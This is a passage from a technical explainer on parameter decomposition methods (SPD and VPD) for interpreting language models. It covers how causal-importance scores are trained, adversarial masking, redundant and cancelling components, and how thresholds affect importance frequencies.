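where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$ keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The last term penalises every importance above 0. Without it, the predictor could give every subcomponent a score of 1, so that nothing was ever removed and the reconstruction was perfect.

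Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the importance functions together. The mask changes with the importance $g$ at a rate of $1-r$, so when $r=0.5$, raising $g$ by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.05. The reconstruction loss pushes $g$ up if a low mask damaged the output, while the penalty always pushes it down. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step is enough, since later steps use new draws.

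### Partial removal

If a model worked with a subcomponent fully removed but not with it half removed, it would still depend on that subcomponent in some way. SPD therefore requires the output to stay intact under any amount of removal. It draws the amount for each subcomponent independently, so a single run also tests a random combination of removals.

Partial masks also make training easier. A mask that was always 0 or 1 would not change smoothly with $g$, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. A subcomponent with a mask of 0 also contributes nothing and receives no training signal, as happens in APD to components outside the selected group. In SPD, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 still has an average mask of 0.5, so training can correct a score that was wrongly low.

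A score of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent does no significant harm, and that leaving it whole is equally acceptable. Using $g$ itself as the mask, without the random numbers, would fix the subcomponent at 95% strength, though the score doesn't mean that the model should run it at that strength. In the finished decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, using the importances as masks gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.99, while keeping every subcomponent with a positive importance at full strength gives 2.94. Random masks give 2.84, because they also leave in part of what the model supposedly doesn't need.

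Training could easily improve the first two of these figures. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that including such masks in the training loss makes reconstruction almost perfect. They don't count this as success, because subcomponents that always appear at exactly the predicted strength can learn a new way of producing the right output. Random masks make such a solution harder to sustain, and the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks chosen to do the most damage.

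### Tests on models with known parts

SPD's first tests used toy models in which the experimenters could say, at least roughly, which parts existed and when the model needed them. The simplest has to reproduce five numbers after squeezing them through two dimensions:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Each input feature is present 5% of the time, with a value between 0 and 1, and has its own column of $W$. A column matters only when its feature is present, so a correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 20 subcomponents. Five matched the columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity between the matching subcomponents and their columns was 1.000, both in this model and in a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The subcomponents had 99.3% and 101.0% of the correct length, respectively, compared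 with about 90% for APD.

A harder version inserts an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the squeezed layer. Every feature passes through this matrix, so its subcomponents should matter for all of them. APD failed on this model, while SPD found the five columns, as well as two subcomponents that together make up the two-dimensional identity matrix.

The remaining models compute $y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for about 100 input features with about half as many neurons, in one, two or three MLPs. Each feature is present 1% of the time. The table counts parts across all of a model's MLPs, so a part that serves one feature can combine subcomponents from several layers in the deeper models.

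| Toy model | Parts that serve one feature each | Parts that serve all features together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | none |
| The same with an identity matrix | 5 | 2 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | none |
| The same with an identity matrix | 40 | 10 |
| 100 functions, one MLP of 50 neurons | 100 | 50 |
| 100 functions, two MLPs of 25 neurons | 100 | 50 |
| 102 functions, three MLPs of 17 neurons | 102 | 51 |

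These results show that a learned score can separate specialised parts from shared ones when both exist, though some are stronger evidence than others. In the model with one MLP, the decomposition had exactly 100 subcomponents available per matrix, so it couldn't have found more than the expected 100. The two-layer run had 400 available, which makes it a better test, though the results for the deeper models varied with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they were originally unsure how the matrix that writes the MLP's output should be decomposed. APD had split it into about 100 parts, one per feature, while SPD found a single block of 50 subcomponents that act together. They prefer SPD's answer and attribute APD's to a badly chosen preset number, but this means that SPD's own result helped determine the answer it was judged against.

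The identity subcomponents serve every feature, but they can matter only on inputs that contain at least one. If the five features each appear independently with probability 5%, 77% of inputs contain none ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). On those inputs the identity matrix receives only zeros, so removing it changes nothing. Its subcomponents can therefore matter on at most 23% of inputs, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues describe them as important on essentially all inputs. With 40 features the limit rises to 87%, although the identity matrix has the same role.

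### A splitting effect that came from negative masks

The toy models also showed the effect of the penalty's coefficient, $\beta_3$. Bushnaq and colleagues varied it and gave the model with one MLP a single feature at a time, with a value of 0.75. With a suitable coefficient, each feature made one subcomponent of the input matrix important. With a lower one, several subcomponents shared a feature. With a higher one, the importances of necessary subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction got worse. The output matrix also split into about one subcomponent per feature, instead of the shared block of 50.

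This splitting appeared to result from the strong penalty, but the function that computed the importance scores also contributed. A function that clamps its output at 0 has no slope below that point, so a subcomponent whose score reached 0 could get stuck there. To prevent this, SPD gave the function a slope of 0.01 below zero. If the small network produced −20, the importance became −0.2, and with $r=0$ so did the mask. The subcomponent then wrote a fifth of its usual output with the sign reversed. Bushnaq and colleagues had reasoned that this should be harmless for a subcomponent that didn't influence the output.

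In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable, so they kept the masks at or above 0 and used the slope only when computing gradients. With this change, the splitting at high penalties largely disappeared. Splitting a shared block into one piece per feature would replace subcomponents that matter for every feature with subcomponents that each matter for only one. A detail of the clamping function could therefore have completely changed how often subcomponents counted as important.

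### The same word with different importance

SPD's importance function receives a single number from its own subcomponent. In a language model, even an accurate number can be insufficient, because whether the model needs a subcomponent at a token can depend on which later tokens attend there. Christensen and Smith (2025) give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The second "bank" probably matters more at "manager", but if both occurrences enter a matrix as the same vector, an importance function that processes each token separately must give them the same score.

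Christensen and Smith therefore placed a small, single-head attention layer before the importance functions. For each token, this layer computes a weighted average over the sequence, using learned information about position. Each subcomponent's small network then receives this average together with the original vector. Training with this extra context was slower, running at 6 steps per second on sequences of 1,024 tokens, compared with 9 for the single-number version.

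They tested the method on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Its inputs were sequences of 64 tokens in which a special token appeared once at a random place and again at the end. The model had to predict the target, the token that followed the first occurrence. The known solution has two steps. In the first layer, the target attends to the special token before it and records that it follows that token. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the target and copies its identity.

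The decomposition had 100 subcomponents available per matrix. The query and key matrices of both layers and the value matrix of the first layer each used one. The value matrix of the second layer used 11. This table shows the average number of important subcomponents at each position.

| Matrix | First special token | Target | Final special token | Random other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
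| Key, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 |
| Value, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Query, layer 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key, layer 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Value, layer 2 | 0.000 | 5.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two special tokens are identical but have opposite scores in several rows. This is the behaviour the "bank" example requires, but position alone could explain it, since the second special token always comes last. The scores at the target are better evidence that context affects the scores, because the target can be any ordinary token and its position varies.

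Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition to predict the final token, so the scores apply only to that task. The decomposed model's final predictions closely matched the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed from the original's by 0.385. The first layer evidently also attends to things that don't affect this prediction. If the loss covered predictions at every position, the count of tokens on which a subcomponent matters would be different.

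Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were active only at "obe" and "Bryant" and one only at "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model sharply reduced the probability of the right sport in the corresponding sentence. The effect on 100 other factual statements was much smaller, which suggests that the subcomponents are specific to these facts.

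This is evidence that parameter decomposition can find narrow parts in a real language model, but not that the attention layer helped. Their settings for the GPT-2 run list an importance function that takes one token's vector, without attention. Two sentences are also far too few to estimate an importance frequency. With so little text, a decomposition can create a small new mechanism in the last layer that outputs "golf" and mark everything else as removable. Christensen and Smith counter this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so that the new mechanism has to work alongside original layers.

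An attention layer still runs when its count of important query and key subcomponents is zero. All its dot products become zero, so softmax gives every token the same weight, and the model may rely on that uniform average.

### One network for all the scores

VPD replaces the thousands of separate importance functions with one transformer. At each position, it takes the inputs to all 24 of the language model's weight matrices (27,648 numbers) and produces 38,912 importances. It has eight layers and attends in both directions, so the score at a comma can depend on later words. A subcomponent's score can also depend on activations in later layers of the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected in 2025 that scoring each layer from its own activations would leave some subcomponents active unnecessarily, because only later layers show whether the model uses their output.

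The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give imply this predictor has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it scores. It only decides how much of each existing subcomponent may be removed, and the masked model must then reproduce the original output by its own computation. Such a powerful predictor would be a problem if it instead supplied the activations from which the model computes its output. Bushnaq and colleagues still think a better design could predict more accurately how much can be removed.

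VPD also changes the random masking by picking a random number of matrices at each position, from 1 to 24, and masking only those. One forward pass can then include everything from a change to a single matrix to a change to all of them. Masking one matrix at a time would require 24 extra forward passes per step.

### What the score measures

An importance of 0.8 is a prediction of how far one can reduce a subcomponent before the damage outweighs the penalty. It does not mean that removing the subcomponent causes 0.8 nats of KL divergence or lowers a logit by 0.8. A simplified calculation shows how much the score depends on the penalty.

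Suppose that reducing one subcomponent to a mask $m$ at one token raises the KL divergence by $K(1-m)^2$, where $K$ is the damage from complete removal, and that nothing else changes. If the reconstruction loss has a weight of 1, averaging over the random masks gives an expected damage of $K(1-g)^2/3$. With a penalty of $\beta g$, the total is lowest at

$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2K},$$

or at 0 if this number is negative.

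| Damage from complete removal, $K$ | $g$ at $\beta=0.001$ | $g$ at $\beta=0.01$ | $g$ at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 nats | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 nats | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3 nats | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.95 can correspond to 0.03, 0.3 or 3 nats of damage, depending on the penalty. At $\beta=0.01$, a tenfold increase in damage from 0.3 to 3 nats raises the score only from 0.95 to 0.995. The actual training objective is more complicated because subcomponents interact, the exponent $p$ changes during training and VPD also penalises frequency.

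Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if unused parts had exactly no effect on the output, and if training had no noise or rounding error, a penalty infinitesimally above zero would be enough to make the right decomposition the best solution. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a score of 1 to every subcomponent with any effect, however small, as $\beta$ approaches 0. But when a network packs many mechanisms into few dimensions, the unused ones still add small amounts of interference, so under a very weak penalty they would be scored as important too. Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty's coefficient is one of the settings that most often need tuning, because too high a value ruins the reconstruction and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents important at once.

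A subcomponent can also have a high score even if removing it alone wouldn't change the output. Suppose that either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the same output. Random masks sometimes weaken both, so training has to protect at least one, and it might give the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Deleting only the first would still leave the output unchanged, because the second is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which later parts of the network compensate for an ablation, and therefore distinguish causal importance from the usual notion of causal dependence.

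In practice, most of VPD's scores act as yes-or-no labels. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a limitation because the real effects of subcomponents vary continuously. They propose replacing the scores with graded cutoffs. The new predictor would estimate how much a user would have to value a short description over an accurate reconstruction before leaving out a given subcomponent at a given token. The user could then choose a short description with only the most influential subcomponents or a longer one that recovers more of the model's performance.

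In the simplified calculation, the cutoff would be $2K/3$, the value of $\beta$ at which $g$ reaches 0. Damages of 0.3 and 3 nats give cutoffs of 0.2 and 2, which preserve the tenfold difference, while the corresponding scores of 0.95 and 0.995 are nearly equal. A component's importance frequency would then be a curve showing the share of tokens on which the component remains necessary at each cutoff.

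## Testing components in combination

Removing components one at a time works well when their contributions add up. The 67-million-parameter model behaves this way on the prompt "< u , v >", where it gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Bushnaq and colleagues deleted two MLP subcomponents that favour this prediction. The probability fell to 0.158 without the first, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without both. The separate drops in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 1.86 and 1.32, and their sum of 3.18 closely predicts the joint drop of 3.22.

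### Pairs that cancel and pairs that duplicate

Ablating one component at a time can give misleading results when components interact. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the correct token's logit is higher by 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88. In one version of the model, component A adds 3 to this difference and component B subtracts 3. In another, components C and D both supply the same contribution of 3, but a later layer uses it only once.

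| Removed | Cancelling pair (A, B) | Redundant pair (C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 (probability 0.88) | 2 (0.88) |
| First only | −1 (0.27) | 2 (0.88) |
| Second only | 5 (0.99) | 2 (0.88) |
| Both | 2 (0.88) | −1 (0.27) |

Single ablations make A and B look essential, although the model would make the same prediction without the pair. They make C and D look useless, although the model needs one of them. If each pair behaves this way on 20% of tokens, single ablations give importance frequencies of 20% for A and B and 0% for C and D. Whether 20% is too high for A and B depends on the definition of importance, but 0% is clearly misleading for C and D, because removing both would harm the model's predictions.

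*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such interactions as logic gates in circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's components that carry out a task. C and D form an OR gate, where either input is enough. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up, as in the bracket example. Most methods for finding circuits start from a normal run and remove parts of the model. This finds AND gates, because removing any one input breaks them, but it can miss parts of OR gates. Starting from a damaged run and restoring one component at a time can miss parts of AND gates but finds OR gates. With both C and D missing, restoring either one raises the logit difference from −1 to 2, so the test finds both.

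According to Chen and colleagues, a greedy search finds only part of an OR gate, because it removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal matters. In the example, it would remove C without effect and then have to keep D. If it started with D, it would keep C instead. Methods that estimate all effects from gradients in one pass find neither C nor D.

Chen and colleagues also show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate, and it can be any of them. The same choice arises at every token, so importance frequencies are partly undetermined. Suppose C and D duplicate each other on 200 of 1,000 tokens. A rule that requires only one of them to be important allows frequencies of 20% and 0%, 10% and 10%, or 3% and 17%. Only the share of tokens on which at least one of them is important is fixed, at 20%. VPD's penalty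 on frequent importance favours an even split, but that split results from the penalty and isn't evidence of which component the model relies on.

### Backups that respond to an ablation

C and D duplicate each other in the normal run. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found a less visible kind of redundancy, in which one component takes over only after another is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another, which made up for some of the damage. Wang and colleagues had reported similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 small in 2022.

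*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much later components compensate for an ablated attention head by comparing the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablation. If the head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.3, ablating the head alone would lead us to classify it as unimportant at that token, even though it contributed 0.5. Ablation can also make later components perform worse, which makes the drop larger than the direct effect.

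These older experiments show that redundancy occurs in real language models, and that a component's backup may be almost inactive until the experimenter removes that component. They tested whole attention heads and layers, so they don't show how often sparse components have backups.

### VPD's criterion

Bushnaq and colleagues require every set of components that contains the important ones to be enough to reproduce the output. With the masks $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$ from the training procedure, this means

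$$f\big(x \mid W'(r)\big) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ with all } r_c \in [0,1],$$

where $f$ gives the model's predictions on text $x$. The requirement also covers the small remainder matrix, which always has an importance of 0.

A weaker rule would remove all the unimportant components together and check the output once, which tests only $r=0$. That rule allows A and B to both have an importance of 0, since removing them together does no harm. VPD's criterion rules this out, because one of the permitted masks removes A and leaves B in place. The methods disagree about both pairs.

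| Rule | Cancelling pair | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component at a time | Both important | Neither |
| Restore one component at a time | Both important | Both |
| Remove everything unimportant at once, keeping as little as possible | Neither | One, either will do |
| VPD's criterion, keeping as little as possible | Both important | One, either will do |

The argument for the stricter criterion is that results from different texts should combine. Suppose one set of components reproduces the output on one text and a second set does so on another. If the criterion holds, the union of the two sets works on both texts, because adding components that a text doesn't need leaves its output unchanged. Under the weaker criterion, the added components might change the output. The weaker criterion would even allow a decomposition that stored each training text in its own component.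 An importance frequency adds up results from many texts, so it is much easier to interpret if a component that scores 0 at a token has no influence there.

### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks cover typical combinations of removals, but a rare combination can do far more damage. If A and B both have an importance of 0, random masks shift the logit difference by an average of 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, while the worst mask shifts it by 3.

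VPD therefore also searches for harmful masks by gradient ascent. The search starts from some values of $r$, runs the masked model and measures its KL divergence from the original. It then computes how the divergence changes with each $r_c$, moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the divergence, and clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times.

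On the cancelling pair, the masks shift the logit difference by $3(r_A - r_B)$. Suppose for simplicity that the search maximises the square of this shift, starting from $r_A=0.6$ and $r_B=0.5$ with a step size of 0.1. The first step moves the values to 0.78 and 0.32, which increases the shift from 0.3 to 1.38. The second would take them past their limits, so they are clipped to 1 and 0, and the shift reaches 3. The search therefore ends with A kept and B deleted, which does the most damage. During training, this result would raise B's importance.

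To evaluate a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same $r_c$ for a subcomponent on all the texts in a batch. A mask then scores well only if it does damage on many texts, which favours systematic faults in the decomposition over accidents in one input. Training uses a version that needs less compute, in which each position in the batch has its own values. These values persist from one batch to the next while the texts change, and the search updates them three times per training step.

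When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks alone, an adversarial search could find masks that made its predictions worse than random.

### Predicting "her" with six subcomponents or 150

An experiment on a single pronoun shows how much the search can change a count. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, starting from the trained predictor's scores. The masked model only had to give "her" a high probability, rather than match all the original predictions, while a penalty pushed as many importances as possible to 0.

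They did this in two ways. The simpler version used only the importances as masks and left six subcomponents. The other version took half its reconstruction loss from random masks and half from adversarial masks found in four steps, and it left 150. They repeated the adversarial version on "The prince lost his crown.", where the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

| Prompt and method | Subcomponents kept | Probability with importances as masks | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
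|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, no adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, with adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, with adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Judging by the first two probability columns, the six subcomponents seem to explain the prediction and even outperform the whole model. They form two understandable routes. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in layer 3. The other two respond to the verb "lost" in the MLP of layer 2 and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895 when the importances serve as masks but 0.275 with random masks.

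The adversarial result shows that the six subcomponents are enough only if the removed ones all stay removed. Some of the removed subcomponents raise the probability of other words, and others normally counteract that effect. An adversarial mask can restore the first group without the second, and the probability of "her" then falls almost to zero. Pruning with random masks left 14 subcomponents, but the probability of "her" under adversarial masks was still below 0.0005.

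The six include no query or key subcomponents, so attention weights all positions equally, which is apparently good enough on such a short prompt. The set of 150 includes a layer 3 key subcomponent at "princess" that is important on almost every token of ordinary text. Pruning without an adversary therefore removed a subcomponent that would be among the most frequently important in the model.

The runs that kept 6 and 150 subcomponents also used different penalty coefficients, 1.0 without an adversary and 0.09 with one, and a stronger penalty alone would remove more subcomponents. The bracket prompt provides a fairer comparison because the coefficients were closer. For the prediction after "v", pruning without an adversary at a coefficient of 0.1 kept 14 subcomponents, while pruning with an adversary at 0.05 kept 158. For the model's prediction of a closing bracket one step earlier, after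 "u", an adversarial run at 0.1 kept 162. The difference in penalties therefore can't account for most of the gap.

Small sets often predict the chosen word better than the original model does, which Bushnaq and colleagues also regard as a warning sign. But this sign doesn't distinguish the two sets, because the set of 150 reaches a probability of 1.000 when the importances serve as masks.

A further test on the bracket prompt is more convincing because it includes a comparison with ordinary ablation of the original model. Removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the adversarially pruned set, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but it stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks. A researcher using the importances as masks would have wrongly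 concluded that the prediction does not depend on layer 1 attention.

### What this means for importance counts

If a method without an adversary found 14 important components where another method found about 160, and this ratio held across a body of text, its average importance frequency would be about 11 times lower, because the frequencies sum to the average number of important components per token. The decrease would vary by component, and the method would be most likely to miss redundant components and those that suppress others.

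Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects any method that selects parts of a network by masking without an adversary, which they say includes a large share of the literature. They infer this from a few predictions by one small model, and the pronoun and bracket experiments did not test other groups' circuits. Many of those methods choose one set of components for a whole collection of prompts, which makes the choice less likely to depend on quirks of a single input. Others replace activations with values from another prompt instead of deleting weights. Chen and colleagues' analysis of OR gates gives independent reason to think that such methods miss components, but it doesn't show that they miss nine out of ten.

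The adversary in the pronoun experiment could also tune its masks to a single prompt, rather than having to share them across texts. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues let it adjust only the subcomponents that had some importance on that prompt, and drew the other masks at random. The drop to below 0.0005 may still include some damage that depends on details specific to this prompt.

### How much robustness to demand

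The full decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, with masks shared across the batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67.2 when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero. A model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary entries equal probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. At 160 steps, the masked model does much worse than that because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. This damage comes entirely from removing components that the decomposition had marked as partly or wholly removable.

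Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Their example is the slight interference from unused circuits in a network that packs more circuits than neurons into a layer. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, with random signs. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around ±1. An adversary that knew the signs could delete all the negative contributions and raise the logit by about 50. To prevent this, the decomposition would have to mark nearly all 10,000 circuits as important on every input, so their importance frequencies would approach 100% even though the network makes no real use of them on most inputs.

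Sharing masks across a batch reduces this problem. If the signs vary independently between 128 inputs, the best shared mask raises the logit by about 3.5 on average. With 12,800 inputs, the average falls to about 0.35. A cancelling pair like A and B that behaves the same way on every input still allows a shift of 3 at any batch size. Larger batches therefore make systematic faults easier to distinguish from accumulated interference, but at 128 inputs the interference could still be as large as a real fault.

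This makes the figures of 25.3 and 40.2 hard to interpret. The search that produced them used the same masks across texts, so accidents in individual texts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But with thousands of subcomponents to adjust, interference could account for some of the damage. One test would be to apply the masks found on one batch to new texts, where damage from systematic faults would persist and damage from interference would mostly disappear.

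Bushnaq and colleagues instead propose the practical standard that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people might actually want to perform. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts to erase a model's knowledge of biology. The model's predictions on other texts should then stay the same, and a mask chosen this way is very unlikely to match the interference on those texts. They concede that the unused circuits slightly influence the output, so leaving them out makes the description only mostly faithful, but much shorter.

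This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, where the user knows which ablations are planned. It is harder to apply to an importance frequency, which doesn't specify an ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model. They suspect much greater robustness is possible and describe their current search as relatively primitive. The search may also be stricter than necessary, since it can separate rank-one subcomponents that belong to the same larger mechanism, though they don't know whether this matters in practice.

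The strength of the search thus affects an importance frequency much as a threshold does. The 99.8% and 16% for the two key components come from a decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained with three adversarial updates per step. A stronger search could raise the 16% considerably, but the 99.8% by at most 0.2 percentage points.

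## Turning token scores into a frequency

VPD gives every subcomponent one importance score per token, so a million tokens of text produce a million scores for each of the 38,912 subcomponents. With a threshold $\tau$, the importance frequency of component $c$ is

$$F_c(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g_{c,t} > \tau\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $g_{c,t}$ is the importance of the component at token $t$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For effects measured by ablation, the effect in nats replaces $g$, and the threshold is also in nats. In their formula for frequency, Bushnaq and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so any positive score counts.

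Papers also report a component's mean importance, mean effect or maximum effect, and these measures can rank the same components differently. For example, an effect of 0.01 nats on every token has the same mean as an effect of 1 nat on 1% of tokens. The same can happen with scores, as in this table of two invented components.

| Invented component | Mean | Maximum | Frequency, threshold 0 | Frequency, threshold 0.5 |
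|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Score of 1 on 10% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The steady component's frequency drops from 100% to 0% as soon as the threshold passes its score, so its frequency at any single threshold describes it poorly. The occasional component has the same frequency at both thresholds.

For scores between 0 and 1, the mean and the frequency are related by

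$$\bar g_c = \int_0^1 F_c(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If we plot frequency against threshold, the mean importance is the area under the curve. The steady component's curve stays at 100% up to a threshold of 0.1 and then falls to 0, so its area is 0.1. The occasional component's curve stays at 10% up to a threshold of 1, so its area is also 0.1.

It also follows that $F_c(\tau) \le \bar g_c/\tau$. A component with a mean importance of one in a million can score above 0.1 on at most ten tokens in a million. This bound doesn't apply at a threshold of 0. A component that scored 0.0000005 on every token would count as dead under VPD's rule, which requires a mean above one in a million, but its importance frequency at threshold 0 would be 100%. Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents often have very small, meaningless positive scores, which make it hard to identify dead subcomponents by counting tokens.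 They prefer to plot the logarithm of each subcomponent's mean importance, where a sharp drop usually separates the subcomponents in use from the rest.

A component's mean effect combines how often it matters with how much it matters when it does. Dividing the total effect by the number of tokens on which the component matters, instead of by all tokens, separates the two. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar correction when they sum one subcomponent's influence on another over a large body of text. They divide the sum by the total importance of the influencing subcomponent, so that it does not look weak just because it is rarely used.

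The maximum effect is useful for finding rare components with large effects. But it depends on a single token and can only grow as the sample gets larger, so a maximum from 10,000 tokens isn't comparable with one from 10 million.

L0 describes a token rather than a component. It is the sum of all the components' importance frequencies, so different distributions of those frequencies can give the same L0. An L0 of 10 could come from ten components that matter on every token or from 1,000 that each matter on 1% of tokens.

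### What the threshold changes in VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues tested three thresholds on the 67-million-parameter model. At each token, they kept at full strength the subcomponents that scored above the threshold, removed all the others, and measured the cross-entropy loss. They also used the original model's training record to find how far through training it had been when it had the same loss.

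| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Score above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 loses only another 0.01 nats per token, compared with the 0.23 nats already lost at a threshold of 0. Raising it further to 0.5 loses another 0.07. Scores between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore account for some of the model's performance, even though most of VPD's scores act as yes-or-no labels.

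Raising the threshold to 0.1 was not guaranteed to do little damage. During training, the mask of a subcomponent with a score of 0.08 never falls below 0.08, so training does not test what happens when that subcomponent is removed completely.

Intruder detection also supports a threshold of 0.1. It tests whether the texts on which a subcomponent is important have something in common. A language model receives several such texts and one on which the subcomponent isn't important, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results "improve drastically" when they ignore scores below 0.1. They think these low scores are mostly noise, and consider filtering them out justified because it barely changes the loss.

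This seems right for describing what a subcomponent does, but the evidence is weaker for counting the tokens on which it matters. An average loss increase of 0.01 nats could be spread evenly across tokens, or it could come from an increase of 1 nat on 1% of them. The intruder test measures whether texts resemble each other, so it could miss a small but real effect on texts that look unrelated. The loss was also measured with one fixed way of removing the low-scoring subcomponents, not one chosen adversarially.

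The paper uses several thresholds for different purposes. The L0 of 205 counts every score above 0. Grouping subcomponents into larger components uses a default threshold of 0.01. A language model labels each subcomponent using examples with scores above 0.1.

It is unclear which threshold was used to calculate the 99.8% and 16% for the two key subcomponents. A threshold of 0 would match the formula for frequency, while 0.1 would match the labelling procedure, which also records how often each subcomponent fires. With a threshold of 0.1, the subcomponent that fires on 99.8% of tokens must have a mean importance of at least 0.0998. With a threshold of 0, its scores could in principle be tiny on most tokens, though this is unlikely for a subcomponent that takes part in the model's attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues have released their code and the trained decomposition, so other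 researchers could recompute the percentages at several thresholds.

### The average component is not typical

Dividing L0 by the number of alive subcomponents gives their average importance frequency, which is 2.1% for the whole model. The average is 1.2% in layer 0, 2.2% in layer 1, 2.5% in layer 2 and 2.6% in layer 3. Layer 3 has slightly fewer alive subcomponents than layer 0 but uses about twice as many at a typical token.

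Few subcomponents need to have frequencies near these averages. Layer 1 has 848 alive subcomponents and an L0 of 18.9. The key subcomponents at 99.8% and 16% and a query subcomponent at 96.7% together account for at least 2.1 of that L0, or 11%. This is a minimum because the frequencies at a threshold of 0 can't be lower than these percentages, whatever threshold produced them. The other 845 subcomponents therefore have an average frequency of at most 2.0%.

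The number of alive subcomponents also varies between matrices within a layer. Layer 1 has 15 for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values, 97 for the attention output and 462 in the MLP.

The average also depends on which subcomponents we include in the denominator. Including the dead ones would lower it from 2.1% to 0.5% for the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues use another definition of "alive" in an experiment that varies the number of available subcomponents. They count a subcomponent as alive if it activates at least once per million tokens, which gives between 6,500 and 7,000 alive subcomponents in the same decomposition, instead of 9,972.

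The lower count is surprising. No score exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with a mean importance above one in a million must have a positive score on more than one token in a million. If "activates" meant any positive score, the experiment should have found at least 9,972. It may have used a higher threshold, or it may have counted only the MLP subcomponents, since the transcoders in the same comparison replace only MLPs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower count covered the whole model, the average frequency would be about 3% instead of 2.1%.

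### Where "constant" begins

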